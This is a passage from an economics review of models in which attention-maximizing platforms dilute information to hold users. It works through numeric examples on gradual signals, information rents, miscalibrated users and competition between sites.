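A platform that can't commit to its future signals needs jumps in belief for another reason. Its user expects no surplus from anything it does later, so information is valuable to her only if it might change her choice now. At a belief of 0.4 she would choose *l*, and a signal that moved her to 0.39 or 0.41 wouldn't change that. She has no reason to wait unless a signal might also take her past 0.5.

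### What happens when beliefs can only move gradually

Proposition 7 of *Engagement Maximization* covers a platform that can use only policies under which the user's belief moves continuously. With two states, one of the user's favourite policies earns this platform as much as any other policy it can use. The 2022 version proved this for a platform that earns the same from everything the user learns, and the 2026 version extends it to any convex engagement measure $G$.

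The proof starts by checking that the user's favourite policy is still available. It is, because Hébert and Woodford showed that someone who controls her own feed can do equally well without jumps. In the example, her belief can follow the path

$$dq_t=\sqrt{2\chi\,q_t(1-q_t)}\;dB_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. The factor in front makes her absorb information at exactly the rate $\chi$. Starting from 0.5, her belief typically moves by about 0.07 in either direction over the first 0.01 units of time. She stops when it reaches 0.269 or 0.731, which takes 0.111 units on average.

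The next step, Lemma 3, limits where any other policy could take her. Outside the range from 0.269 to 0.731, even her favourite feed would not be worth her time, so no feed the platform could offer would keep her. Since her belief can't jump over the ends of this range, she must leave at one of them or somewhere in between. (If she has more than two actions, there may be several such ranges, but a continuous belief can't get from one to another.)

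It remains to find the policy within this range that earns the platform the most. Call the two ends $q^1$ and $q^2$. Because $G$ is convex, its graph never rises above the straight line between its values at the ends. Any distribution $\pi$ of final beliefs within the range and with average $q_0$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G(q)]\;\le\;\frac{q^2-q_0}{q^2-q^1}\,G(q^1)+\frac{q_0-q^1}{q^2-q^1}\,G(q^2).$$

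The right-hand side is the platform's payoff if she always leaves at one end or the other, as she does under her favourite policy. The platform wants her to learn as much as possible, but the most she will now accept is the amount she would choose herself.

In the example, the information she absorbs falls from about 0.424 nats to 0.111, so a platform paid by the nat loses almost three quarters of its revenue. Her answer is right 73.1% of the time instead of 92.4%. If the platform adds nothing to her favourite policy, she keeps the full surplus of 0.24.

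This policy is also credible, because at any belief between 0.269 and 0.731, the platform's best plan for the rest of the visit is to continue as before.

### What the right to leave is worth

The user could leave at any time under the dilution too, but this option did not make her better off. To see the difference, suppose she had to agree in advance to stay until her belief reached 0.924 or 0.076.

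With gradual clues, this agreement would leave her with no surplus, as the dilution does. If she can leave whenever she likes, she stays only until her belief reaches 0.731 or 0.269 and keeps a surplus of 0.24, which is therefore the value of her right to leave.

Under the dilution, the right to leave does not help the user. If she leaves before the signal arrives, she has lost time and learned nothing, and by the time it arrives, the platform has already had all the time it wanted from her. The right helps her only if she can leave with some useful information while the platform still wants her to stay.

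### Small jumps and large ones

The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* also covers cases between these two extremes. Hébert and Zhong put a bound $d$ on how far the user's belief can move in a single jump, measured here as the change in the probability she gives to R. By Lemma 2 of that version, she can leave only with a belief at most $d$ away from the range in which she would want to keep learning, which in the example means between $0.269-d$ and $0.731+d$.

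The lemma implies that the platform gains little from very small jumps. If no jump can exceed 0.01, the user leaves with a belief of at most 0.741 in either state, so the platform can teach her at most 0.121 nats, compared with 0.111 when jumps are impossible. If jumps can be as large as 0.1, the maximum rises to 0.239 nats.

At the other extreme, Proposition 6 of the 2022 version shows that a large enough bound has no effect. From a starting belief of 0.5, the dilution is the only optimal policy without a bound, and it requires the belief to jump by about 0.424, to 0.924. Any smaller bound therefore reduces the platform's earnings. Lemma 2 is too loose to show this, because it rules out a final belief of 0.924 only when $d$ is below about 0.193.

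Hébert and Zhong do not work out how much surplus the user keeps at intermediate bounds. With a bound of 0.4, the platform could dilute a signal that is right 90% of the time. She would absorb 0.368 nats and keep a surplus of 0.064. The platform can get her to absorb more by first moving her belief to 0.51 or 0.49. From 0.51, a jump of 0.4 takes her to 0.91. She is willing to wait for it because continuing is worth about 0.039 to her and leaving only 0.02. If her belief switches between 0.49 and 0.51 until it jumps to 0.09 or 0.91, she absorbs 0.391 nats and her surplus falls to 0.039. The platform may have even better options.

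A given bound also affects some users more than others. The credible policy from the last section that switches a user's belief between 0.4 and 0.6 never has to move it by more than 0.25 at once. With a bound of 0.25, the platform can therefore still use that policy to take the whole surplus of a user who starts at 0.4, but it can't carry out the policy it would choose for someone who starts undecided.

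### How the platform can take the surplus back

In the continuous case, Proposition 7 shows only that the user's favourite policy is among the platform's best. Other policies may earn the platform just as much, so Hébert and Zhong go further than the proposition when they say the user receives the full surplus. For example, a platform paid only for what she absorbs could add 0.12 units of silence at the start, which would eliminate her surplus without changing its earnings.

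Such a platform has no reason to add the silence, but a platform that earns even slightly more from a longer visit does. The argument for silence in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also applies here, because a belief can pause and still follow a continuous path. With the silence, the user's visits would last 0.231 units on average instead of 0.111.

Without a capacity limit, a ban on jumps would barely restrict a platform that is paid for the user's time. The platform could send no information for almost half a unit of time, then move her belief to certainty along a continuous but arbitrarily fast path. Someone who checked her belief only at intervals longer than this move could not distinguish it from a jump.

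A platform paid for information can also take the surplus back if there are more than two states. In a footnote, Hébert and Zhong consider such a case, where the user has two actions. Under her favourite gradual policy, her belief moves back and forth along a line segment. The platform can't push her belief past the ends of this segment, but it can move it sideways by teaching her things that don't affect her choice.

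In the example of the damp flat and the mattress, suppose the user starts out 50% sure that the flat is damp and 50% sure that the mattress is comfortable. The platform first shows her content about the mattress until she is 74% sure whether it is comfortable, which takes 0.120 nats on average. It then gives her the information about damp in the way she would have chosen. Her belief never jumps, and she never expects to have more mattress content ahead of her than she did when she arrived, so she has no reason to leave early. The mattress content lowers her payoff by 0.24, which is her whole surplus.

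For the per-click platform, this is as good as the best policy with jumps, provided it values knowledge of the mattress the way the teacher valued the second question. Hébert and Zhong's general statement that an optimal policy cannot have continuous paths therefore needs an exception. The per-click platform never wants her to know more about damp than she wants to know, so it doesn't have to take her past the point where she would leave. But it does have to commit in advance, because once the mattress content is over, it would be tempted to show her more.

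The per-impression platform would prefer to teach her only about damp if it could use jumps. If it can't, it adds content about mattresses, because she won't accept any more information about damp.

| Policy | Accuracy about damp | Nats about damp | Nats about the mattress | Average visit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps possible, all learning earns the same | 0.924 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.424 | 0 |
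| Gradual only, two states, no silence | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.24 |
| Gradual only, platform paid for time | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Gradual only, mattress content available | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the ban on jumps shortens the user's visit but leaves her no better off, because the loss from a worse decision equals the gain from the time saved. Anyone else who depends on that decision is worse off than if jumps were allowed. The user benefits only if the platform has no profitable way to fill her time, whether with silence or other content.

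### What slow information does in other models

In other models of gradual information, the limit can even hurt the person who receives the information. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) studies a sender who wants a decision maker to take particular actions. The decision maker's belief moves continuously, and the sender can release information only up to a maximum rate. The decision maker acts at every moment instead of waiting for an answer, so learning takes up none of her time.

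When the limit on signals is tighter, the sender provably chooses to reveal less in the long run, even though it could reveal the same amount more slowly. This lowers the decision maker's payoff if she values information.

In one of their examples, a risky action earns the decision maker 1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, so she takes it only if she thinks the good state is at least 2/3 likely. Her initial belief is 1/2. If information can arrive quickly, the sender continues until she knows the truth, and she eventually earns an average of 1/2 per unit of time. If information is slow, the sender stops as soon as her belief reaches 2/3, because more evidence might lead her to avoid the risky action for a long time. At 2/3 she is indifferent between taking the risky action and not taking it, so she gains nothing from what she has learned. This tight limit on the speed of information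 therefore leaves her with exactly her no-information payoff, whereas the limit in Proposition 7 lets the user earn more than that.

The results differ because Escudé and Sinander's sender may want to stop informing the decision maker once she does what it wants, whereas a platform that benefits from what its user learns always wants to tell her more.

*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023) also limits how fast information can arrive, but it allows jumps. The sender wants the receiver to choose one particular action and cannot commit to future signals, and listening is costly. However small the cost, in one equilibrium the receiver doesn't listen and gets the no-information payoff. But as the cost approaches zero, other equilibria can give the receiver any payoff between that one and the payoff from learning the whole truth.

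The receiver's outcome depends on what the sender and receiver expect of each other. A receiver who expects more information will wait for it, so the sender gains nothing by stopping early. Che and colleagues argue that this also holds when beliefs follow a Brownian path, so a ban on jumps would not by itself guarantee the receiver a good outcome. The prospect of users waiting would not push an engagement-maximising platform to provide more information, because the platform benefits when they wait.

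In a model by Henry and Ottaviani, the receiver gets the best possible outcome. The sender in that model can't pause without abandoning the project. Che and colleagues argue that if the sender could pause, there would again be many equilibria, and the receiver could do much worse.

### What a real limit might be

Hébert and Zhong use the continuous case to show why jumps matter, and do not claim that any real platform faces such a limit. The limit could come from the evidence itself. Escudé and Sinander give the example of scientific questions on which consensus builds over dozens of studies, each of which takes time to carry out and review. Many everyday questions may be similar. No single review proves that a flat is damp, and a reader who suspects that some reviews are fake will not completely change her mind because of any one of them.

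But weak evidence doesn't guarantee small changes in belief. Suppose each review is right 80% of the time and the user reads them one by one. The first moves her belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and she leaves because she already knows more than she would have chosen to. If the platform instead releases two reviews at once, her belief jumps to about 0.94 or 0.06 when they agree. She is protected only if she sees each piece of evidence separately and can leave before the next one.

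A regulator could try to achieve this by requiring platforms to show relevant material as soon as they have it. This rule would restrict what a platform may withhold, which differs from the limit in Proposition 7, and nobody has shown that it would have the same effect. The rule would also have to stop the platform from using silence or irrelevant content to take back what the user gains.

For many questions, such as whether a shop is open or who won a match, the evidence doesn't limit the signals, because a single item can give the user the answer. A platform that knows the answer can still make her wait for it.

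## Which other assumptions does the result rest on?

A platform that can only move beliefs gradually may have to leave its users a surplus. The zero-surplus result also rests on assumptions about what the platform earns money from, what it knows about the user, and what each side wants. The assumption about what it knows matters most. Several of the others can fail without giving the user any surplus.

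### A platform with nothing left to teach

The proof that the participation constraint binds relies on Assumption 1 of *Engagement Maximization*, that the platform's ideal policy would take more of the user's time than the information is worth to her. The assumption fails if she can learn everything the platform wants to teach her in little time. The platform then gives her the full answer, has nothing more to gain from her, and leaves her the remaining surplus.

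We can calculate such a case from Assumption 1, though Hébert and Zhong don't work one out. With a capacity of 1, the undecided user in the running example needs 0.693 units of time on average to absorb the full answer. The answer is worth 1 to her, so she accepts it if $0.693\,\kappa\le 1$, which means her delay cost $\kappa$ is at most $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44. The table shows what happens when the platform earns the same from everything she learns.

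| Delay cost | Accuracy she would choose | Accuracy the platform provides | Surplus she keeps | Surplus under her own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1.4 | 0.807 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.924 | 0 | 0.24 |

At a delay cost of 1, the user keeps 0.31 of a possible 0.43. She loses the rest because the platform makes her fully certain, when she would have stopped at 88% certainty.

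Higher stakes have a similar effect to a lower delay cost, because both make the full answer more attractive relative to the time it takes. The user's initial uncertainty matters too. At a delay cost of 1, a user who starts out 80% sure of R would have to spend 0.50 units of time on a full answer worth only 0.4 to her. She won't accept it, so the platform can use up the small surplus she might have had.

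A platform paid for her time can still take the 0.31 by giving her no information for the first 0.31 units of time and then following the same policy. This lengthens the average visit from 0.69 units to 1.

A platform paid for what the user learns can also take her whole surplus, if it has something else to teach her. Suppose it also earns from teaching her about mattresses, as in the example of the damp flat. Once it has planned to tell her everything about damp, it can add 0.31 nats about the mattress, enough to make her 87% sure whether it is comfortable, and this reduces her surplus to zero. This is an exception to Proposition 4, which states that such a platform can do as well as possible by teaching her only about damp. The proof omits the case where there is nothing more about damp to teach.

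The user keeps a surplus only if the platform runs out of everything it earns from. That might happen on a site that answers one narrow question, but a general feed has far more content than anyone can absorb.

### A platform that cannot tell its users apart

The result assumes that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly. The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* describes this as what platforms would achieve with unlimited data and computing power. If the platform's knowledge is imperfect, some users end up better off than they would be with no information.

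The simplest case is a platform that doesn't know how much users mind waiting. Suppose users can absorb the answer instantly, and half of them lose 2 per unit of time they wait while the other half lose 1. To keep the first group, the platform has to send the answer at a rate of at least 2. At a rate of 2, users in the second group wait half a unit of time on average, lose 0.5, and keep a surplus of 0.5. The platform could take this surplus by sending the answer at a rate of 1, but the first group would leave.

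Economists call a gain of this kind an *information rent*. A shopkeeper who can't tell rich customers from poor ones faces the same problem, because a price low enough for the poor is less than the rich would be willing to pay. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) finds that viewers also keep a rent in a different model, where a platform directs their attention to creators and cannot observe the characteristics of either group. The platform's best algorithm then obtains less attention from viewers and less effort from creators than it would with full information.

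If the platform knows a user's delay cost but not her belief, some users may keep a surplus. Suppose some users are undecided and the others are 80% sure of R. A plain dilution at a rate of 5 keeps both groups. The more confident users get no surplus, but the undecided users wait 0.2 units for an answer worth 1 and get a surplus of 0.6. If more than 40% of users are undecided, the platform does better with a rate of 2, which keeps the undecided users for 0.5 units but loses the others, so no one gets a surplus.

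More elaborate policies might reduce the 0.6, but no policy that keeps the confident users waiting can reduce it to zero. To see why, take any plan that a confident user might follow. Let $A$ be her average payoff, net of delay cost, when the state is R, and $B$ the same when it is L. She could get 0.6 by leaving at once, so she follows the plan only if

$$0.8A+0.2B\ge 0.6,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad B\ge 3-4A .$$

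An undecided user could follow the same plan, and would expect

$$0.5A+0.5B\;\ge\;1.5\,(1-A).$$

The most anyone can get is 1, so $A$ is at most 1. It equals 1 only if the confident user never waits when the state is R. But then she would know that the state was L if she was still on the site, and she would leave. So if she waits at all, $A$ is below 1 and the undecided user has a positive surplus. The platform can't avoid this by offering separate feeds, because the undecided user could choose the feed meant for the other group.

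However, the platform loses nothing by not knowing which way a user leans. A user who is 80% sure of R and one who is 80% sure of L both value the answer at 0.4, so dilution at a rate of 5 leaves neither with a surplus. The platform has to leave rents in this example because it doesn't know how uncertain its users are.

This seems to conflict with *Getting the Agent to Wait*, in which Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh study two groups of users whose beliefs are private. The platform shows everyone the same feed. Both groups stay until a signal prompts one of them to leave, after which the platform knows which group remains and can tailor the rest of the feed to it. This signal comes sooner than in a personalised feed but may give the departing group little information, because a full answer would make the other group leave as well. Saeedi and colleagues say that the platform still captures the full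 surplus by trading speed against quality in this way.

That can happen in their model because any small change in the user's belief changes her best choice. A plan that is just acceptable to one group may then be worse for the other group than leaving, so neither can gain by copying the other. In the two-action example, *r* can be an optimal choice for both an undecided user and a confident one if they leave at once, and copying is beneficial.

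Their Proposition 6 also allows users a surplus. Under the policy the platform settles on in the long run, each group must be willing to stay, but one group may strictly prefer staying. So the platform can sometimes take the whole surplus from users whose beliefs it doesn't know, but not always.

### A user who misjudges what she has to gain

A platform that knows the user perfectly holds her to the payoff she *thinks* she would get without it. So far we have assumed that this is also the payoff she would actually get, but the two differ if her belief is poorly calibrated.

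Suppose she is 80% sure of R, although the evidence supports only 50%, and the platform knows this. Under a dilution at a rate of 5, she learns the state after 0.2 units on average and ends up with 0.6. She thinks her guess is worth the same, so by her own estimate she gains nothing. But *r* is right only half the time, so her guess is really worth 0 and she gains 0.6.

An underconfident user loses. Someone who is 60% sure of R when she should be 80% sure thinks her guess is worth 0.2, and the platform holds her until she has only 0.2 left. Had she acted at once, she would have averaged 0.6. In general, if her belief $q$ is above 0.5 and the correct probability is $q^*$, a plain dilution leaves her with a true surplus of

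$$(2q-1)-(2q^*-1)=2(q-q^*).$$

An overconfident user is harder to keep engaged, so the platform has to give her the answer quickly. She benefits more than she realises because the answer often corrects a mistake she was about to make.

The platform can recover some of this by catering to her bias, as *Getting the Agent to Wait* predicts. Suppose it uses the earlier policy, which immediately confirms R to three quarters of the users for whom R is true and makes everyone else wait half a unit on average. A user who is 80% sure of R still expects a surplus of exactly 0.6. She thinks she has a 60% chance of immediate confirmation, but the platform, which gives R a probability of 50%, puts that chance at 37.5%. It therefore expects the average visit to last 0.31 units, compared with 0.2 under the plain dilution. Her true surplus falls from 0.6 to 0.375.

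She may also be wrong about the value of the information. The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* notes that the function $\hat u$ need only describe the value she places on information, which could come from mistaken beliefs. Such mistakes change the conclusion about her welfare but not the mathematics. Suppose she thinks the answer will improve her payoff by 1, but it will improve it by only 0.6. The platform keeps her for half a unit of time, which lowers her payoff by 1, so she ends up 0.4 worse off than if she had never opened the site. If she had instead expected an improvement of 0.6 and received 1, she would have left sooner and ended up 0.4 better off.

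A user decides whether to leave based on how valuable she expects the information to be, so the floor of zero applies only to the surplus she expects. If she overrates what she will learn, her actual surplus can be negative on average, even though she is free to leave. An engagement-maximising platform has an incentive to encourage that mistake.

### Money instead of attention

The seller in the earlier comparison, who charged a fee and knew how much the user would pay, also left her with no surplus but took less of her time. Either business model can therefore leave the user with no surplus, but only platforms that profit from attention take the extra time.

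The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* concludes from this kind of comparison that paying with attention is inefficient. It assumes the seller earns only from the fee, which leaves out what the extra attention is worth to advertisers. To include that value, we can return to the user with a capacity of 1 and a delay cost of 2, and suppose that advertisers pay $r$ for each nat she absorbs, in the same units as her payoff.

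A platform that could combine advertising with a fee would choose the information that maximises the two sources of income together. Each nat costs the user 2 and earns the platform $r$, so the platform would choose what she would want if a nat cost her only $2-r$. The accuracy would satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2}{2-r}.$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.5. If the platform can charge a fee, it gives her an answer that is right 79% of the time, keeps her for 0.18 units and charges her 0.22, for a total income of 0.31. If it can't charge a fee, it keeps her for 0.424 units and earns only 0.21. The ban on fees therefore reduces the platform's income by about a third and more than doubles her time on the site, while she has no surplus in either case.

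The fee falls as advertising becomes more valuable, and reaches zero when $r$ is about 1.2, which is also the value of $\lambda$ in the engagement-maximising platform's problem. At that value of $r$, a platform that could charge the user would choose not to, and would show her exactly what the engagement-maximising platform shows her. At higher values of $r$, it would pay her to stay longer.

Free access therefore wastes time in this example only if advertisers value a user's attention at less than about 1.2 per nat. Whether they do is an empirical question. The model also leaves out the cost of collecting fees and any benefit or harm to people who see the advertisements.

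### A platform that cares what she decides

Most website owners care about more than how long visitors stay. A shop wants its visitors to buy something, and a partisan news outlet wants its readers to vote a certain way.

Theorem 3 of *Attention Capture* covers the case with two states and two actions, where the platform's payoff is the value it gets from the user's time plus the value it gets if she chooses one particular action. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the platform's best policy is "bang-bang", meaning that it either concentrates on attention, as in the earlier sections, or makes a single attempt at persuasion on a fixed date, with just enough useful information to make the wait worthwhile.

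A version of the running example shows why it might go to one extreme. Suppose the user gives R a probability of 0.3, can absorb information instantly, and has a delay cost of 2. Without information she would choose *l* and expect 0.4. The platform wants her to choose *r*. At time $T$ it sends one signal, which moves her belief either to 0 or to some $p$ of at least 0.5. By the martingale property, the belief moves to $p$ with probability $0.3/p$, and she then chooses *r*. Her decision improves by $1.2-0.6/p$ on average, so the longest she will wait is

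$$T=0.6-\frac{0.3}{p}.$$

The chance that she chooses *r* and the time she will wait therefore always add up to 0.6. If the platform sends the signal at once, it can use the weakest one that still persuades her, with $p=0.5$, and she chooses *r* 60% of the time. If it keeps her waiting for the maximum of 0.3 units, it has to tell her the truth, and she chooses *r* only 30% of the time. The platform should persuade her at once if it gains more from one extra choice of *r* than from one extra unit of time, and hold her for as long as possible if it gains less. No intermediate wait is better when each unit of time earns the platform the same amount.

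The user gains nothing at either extreme. When the platform persuades her immediately, she loses no time, but the signal never improves her decision. It either confirms *l*, which she would have chosen anyway, or leaves her indifferent between the two actions.

If users can absorb information instantly and the platform always prefers a longer visit for any given decision, it can add silence until users' surplus is gone, without changing what anyone decides. So a motive besides engagement protects users only if delay hurts the platform. For instance, a letting agency that is paid when a tenant moves into a flat she likes would want to tell her quickly which flat is dry, and she would keep the benefit.

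In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh and colleagues allow the platform's payoff to depend in almost any way on the state, the action and the time. With two states and two actions, the best policy can combine a stage of the "plot twists" described earlier with a stage in which conclusive news arrives at random and leads the user to act. Persuasion plays a larger part when the platform gains more from it. The action that the news leads to depends on whether delay raises or lowers the value of the desired action to the platform.

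### A user who enjoys the wait

People also follow stories and sports because they enjoy not knowing what will happen next. Theorem 5 of *Attention Capture* covers a user who gets no practical benefit from information but enjoys suspense, an idea Koh and Sanguanmoo take from Ely, Frankel and Kamenica. At each moment she enjoys the expected variation in her belief over the next period, and she leaves when this no longer makes up for her delay cost. Similarly, a football fan stops watching once one team is too far ahead.

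Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a close and surprising connection between this problem and that of a platform without commitment. We can see part of the reason if we measure variation by the variance of the next change in belief. By the martingale property,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q_{t+1}-q_t)^2\mid q_t\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[q_{t+1}^2\mid q_t\right]-q_t^2 .$$

A fan's suspense in one period is the expected increase in $q^2$, where $q$ is her belief, so her total remaining suspense is the expected increase in $q^2$ between now and when she leaves. Like the decision value, $q^2$ is a convex function of her belief. If she starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the result, the total variance is 0.25, whatever happens along the way. If she values each unit of variance at 4, the whole match is worth 1 to her, the same as the full answer in the running example. With a delay cost of 2 per unit of time, a platform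 can hold her for half a unit of time on average, and she gains nothing overall from watching.

The platform's earnings again determine how it spreads suspense over time. If each extra minute earns it less than the one before, it supplies suspense at a steady, predictable pace, and the user's belief keeps moving up or down. If each extra minute earns it more, it supplies suspense at random, and her belief follows a predictable path until something decisive happens, as in a match that ends with the next goal.

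A user may also like being on the platform. The 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* includes this in the delay cost, which is the value of her time elsewhere minus the pleasure she gets from the site. Making the site more pleasant therefore doesn't necessarily make her better off. If it lowers her delay cost from 2 to 1, a platform paid for her time can hold her for twice as long, and her surplus is still zero once we count the pleasure. The argument fails if she enjoys the site more than anything else she could be doing. Her delay cost is then negative, so she has no reason to leave and the platform doesn't need information to keep her.

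### Rising delay costs, interruptions and skipping

An hour of a user's time is usually worth more to her late in the evening than at the start, and the pleasure of using a platform wears off. When delay costs rise in this way, the simple argument about silence no longer works, because silence pushes the rest of the visit into a period when her time is worth more to her, and she might leave partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo nevertheless report in *Attention Capture* that their results extend to delay costs that are not constant.

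For users with limited capacity, the 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* proves a narrower result. Its Theorem 2 assumes that the decision and the measure of information are symmetric, that the user considers all states equally likely, and that her delay cost is already high enough for the participation constraint to bind and eventually stops rising. The platform's best policy is then a dilution whose signal changes over time. At each moment, the platform offers the signal it would choose if her current delay cost were permanent, so she is always indifferent between staying and leaving.

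In the running example, if the delay cost rises from 2 to 3, the accuracy of the signal falls from 92.4% to 81%, and the signal arrives about twice as often. Users who wait longer therefore leave with worse answers. Hébert and Zhong say they have no reason to think their main results fail without the symmetry, but they have not been able to prove that they hold.

Users don't always choose when to leave. In an extension of *Getting the Agent to Wait*, outside events interrupt them at random. The platform doesn't have to send the answer any faster to compensate. A waiting user expects no more from staying than from leaving, so an interruption doesn't make her worse off on average. Suppose that users of the plain dilution, who receive the answer at a rate of 2, are also interrupted at a rate of 2. Half of them now leave without an answer. The platform loses because the average visit falls from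 0.5 to 0.25 units, but users' average surplus is still zero.

Finally, a user might stay on the platform but pay attention to only some of what it shows her. Proposition 5 of the 2022 version of *Engagement Maximization* shows that she can't gain by doing this. Ignoring a signal makes her decision no better, and she still spends the same time waiting.

The proof takes the timing of the content as given, so it doesn't cover a user who can recognise irrelevant items at a glance and skip ahead to the next one. Skipping would in effect raise her capacity. If it doubled her capacity in the running example, she could absorb the full answer in 0.35 units of time, and a platform paid for what she learns would give it to her and leave her a surplus of 0.31. The platform would also gain, because she would absorb 0.693 nats instead of 0.424. It would have a reason to prevent skipping only if the skipped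 items were the ones that earned it money.

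## Does competition between platforms give the benefit back?

In the models so far, a user who left the platform had nowhere else to learn. Leaving was worth only her decision value, so the platform didn't have to offer her more than that. A rival site raises what she can get by leaving. If she could get a surplus of 0.5 elsewhere, the first platform has to offer her at least 0.5 to keep her.

Suppose two review sites both know which flat is damp. The undecided user of the running example can absorb the answer at once, loses 2 per unit of time and can move freely between the sites. If one site sends the answer at a rate of 2, which would leave her no surplus, the other can attract all her time with a rate of 3. The first can respond with a rate of 4, and the sites keep raising their rates until the answer comes immediately. Knoepfle notes in *Dynamic Competition for Attention* that a user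 with two or more perfectly informed senders would learn everything in one visit. She would keep almost the whole value of the answer.

Both sites hold the same information here. Knoepfle's main results concern sites that each know something the others don't.

### Sites that each hold part of the answer

At the start of each round, every site announces what it will reveal about its own piece of information, and with what probability. The user sees all the announcements, then either visits one site at a fixed cost $c$ or stops and makes her decision. Sites earn the same from every visit, whatever she decides, and can commit to an announcement only for the current round.

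Knoepfle constructs an equilibrium in which every site uses a dilution. On each visit, site $i$ reveals its whole piece with probability $\lambda_i$ and otherwise reveals nothing, where

$$\lambda_i=\frac{c}{r_i}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the *residual value* of the site's piece, meaning how much it would improve her decision, on average, if she already knew everything the other sites know. Her visits to site $i$ therefore cost her $r_i$ in total. She ends up with all the information and a surplus of

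$$\text{value of all the information}-\sum_i r_i .$$

A single site's residual value is the value of everything, which gives the familiar surplus of zero.

When several sites compete, each can take as much of a user's attention as its information is worth to her beyond what the others provide. If it tried to take more, she would skip it and make do with the others. It doesn't have to accept less, because it could wait until the others had finished and then act as a monopolist over whatever she still wanted to know.

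To put numbers on one of Knoepfle's examples, suppose the user wants to estimate a flat's heating bill, and her payoff is minus the square of her error. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent estimates add up. She starts with a precision of 1, so she expects a loss of 1 if she acts at once. The sites' estimates have a total precision of 3, so learning them all would raise her precision to 4 and cut her expected loss to 0.25, a gain of 0.75.

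If two sites each hold information with a precision of 1.5, a user who skips one has a precision of 2.5 and an expected loss of 0.4. Using both lowers the loss to 0.25, so each site adds only 0.15 and she keeps a benefit of 0.45. The table shows this and other cases for short rounds.

| Who holds the estimates | Gain from a better estimate | Cost of waiting | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
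| Two sites with 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Two sites with 1.5 each | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Three sites with 1 each | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Very many sites with 3 in total | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Two sites with the same estimate of precision 3 | 0.75 | almost 0 | 0.75 |
| Two sites with the same estimate of precision 0.9 | 0.47 | almost 0 | 0.47 |

Mergers between sites hurt the user, and she does best when the sites share a given amount of independent information evenly. But dividing that information among more sites never returns the whole benefit, because each small piece still adds something. She gets the whole benefit only if the new sites also bring new information. Then, as the number of equally precise sites grows, she learns the true value exactly, and what she gives up in total to visit them falls to zero.

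The last row illustrates a result Knoepfle proves for correlated sources. Two sites that repeat the same mediocre estimate can be better for her than two independent sites whose combined information is more than three times as precise. She learns less, but neither site can make her wait for information she could get from the other.

### When the pieces are worth little apart

Knoepfle's theorem requires the sites' pieces of information to be *substitutes*. This means that, whatever a user has already learned elsewhere, a site's piece must be worth at least as much to her now as it would be, on average, after she had learned all the other sites' information.

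If the sites' pieces of information are complements, competition may not benefit the user at all. Suppose each of two sites knows the result of one coin toss, and the user has to guess whether the coins match. One result alone is useless to her. Once she has it, the site with the other result is a monopolist and can take the full value of the answer. She foresees this and won't make even one visit for the first result, so she learns nothing. A single site that knew both results would tell her the answer, though it would leave her no surplus either. For less extreme complements, Knoepfle conjectures that the sites take the whole surplus in every equilibrium.

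Information that looks like a substitute can also fail the condition. Suppose three sites each hold one independent review that is right 80% of the time, and the user has to choose between two flats. After one review, she is 80% sure. A second review can't give her a reason to change her choice, since at worst it takes her back to 50%, but the second and third can if they both disagree with the first. The second and third reviews are therefore each worth more once she has seen the other, so the theorem doesn't apply.

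Even where the theorem applies, it describes the equilibrium that is best for the user. Knoepfle does not rule out other equilibria in which the user keeps less of the benefit.

### Switching costs and hidden offers

In the earlier example of two sites that both know the full answer, suppose that switching sites lowers the user's payoff by 0.3, perhaps because she has to open an account. If the other site can publicly commit to answering her on arrival, switching is worth 0.7 to her. Her current site must match that to keep her, so it can make her wait at most 0.15 units of time on average.

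The user does much worse if she finds out how the other site treats her only after she has moved. Going back would then lose her another 0.3, so that site can make her wait as well. Each site can always leave her 0.3 less than she expects from the other, and the only surplus consistent with this is zero. The result would be the same if switching lost her only 0.01. The economist Peter Diamond described this problem in 1971 for shops whose prices customers learn only by visiting. Knoepfle's user avoids it because she sees every offer before she chooses, and the site she visits has to keep its promise for that round.

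Software that compares platforms for a user could make switching almost effortless, but she would still have to know which offers to believe. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models personal AI agents that collect recommendations from several platforms and choose one. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item suits the user, and her agent discovers the truth only about the items she consumes. If agents believe the platforms' descriptions, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match. The agents then choose at random, which can be worse for users than not switching.

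An agent can do better by keeping a record of how much each platform has exaggerated, but building one takes time. Suppose a user's original platform gives her 0.5 per visit, one rival would give her 1, and eighteen others would give her nothing, while all twenty claim to offer 1. Zheng and colleagues' bound implies that she averages at most 0.15 over her first ten visits. The number of visits that guarantees her a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, users with such agents ended up better off than on their original platform in an artificial market, but not in one based on Amazon data.

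### Free entry and uniform news

*Coordination Motives and Competition for Attention in Information Markets* (Galperti and Trevino, 2020) studies news sources that enter the market freely and earn only from attention, so new sources keep arriving until none can make a profit. Each source decides how accurately to report and how clearly to write, and more of either raises its costs. Readers then divide their attention among the sources. They want to know the facts, but they may also care what other readers know, because they want to act like them or unlike them.

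In equilibrium, all sources almost always choose the same combination of accuracy and clarity, even if readers would have given attention to several kinds. Each new source leaves less attention for the others, until only one kind can cover its costs. Which kind survives depends on production costs and on how much readers want to act alike. If clear reporting is expensive and readers care little about acting alike, the least clear sources can be the only ones left.

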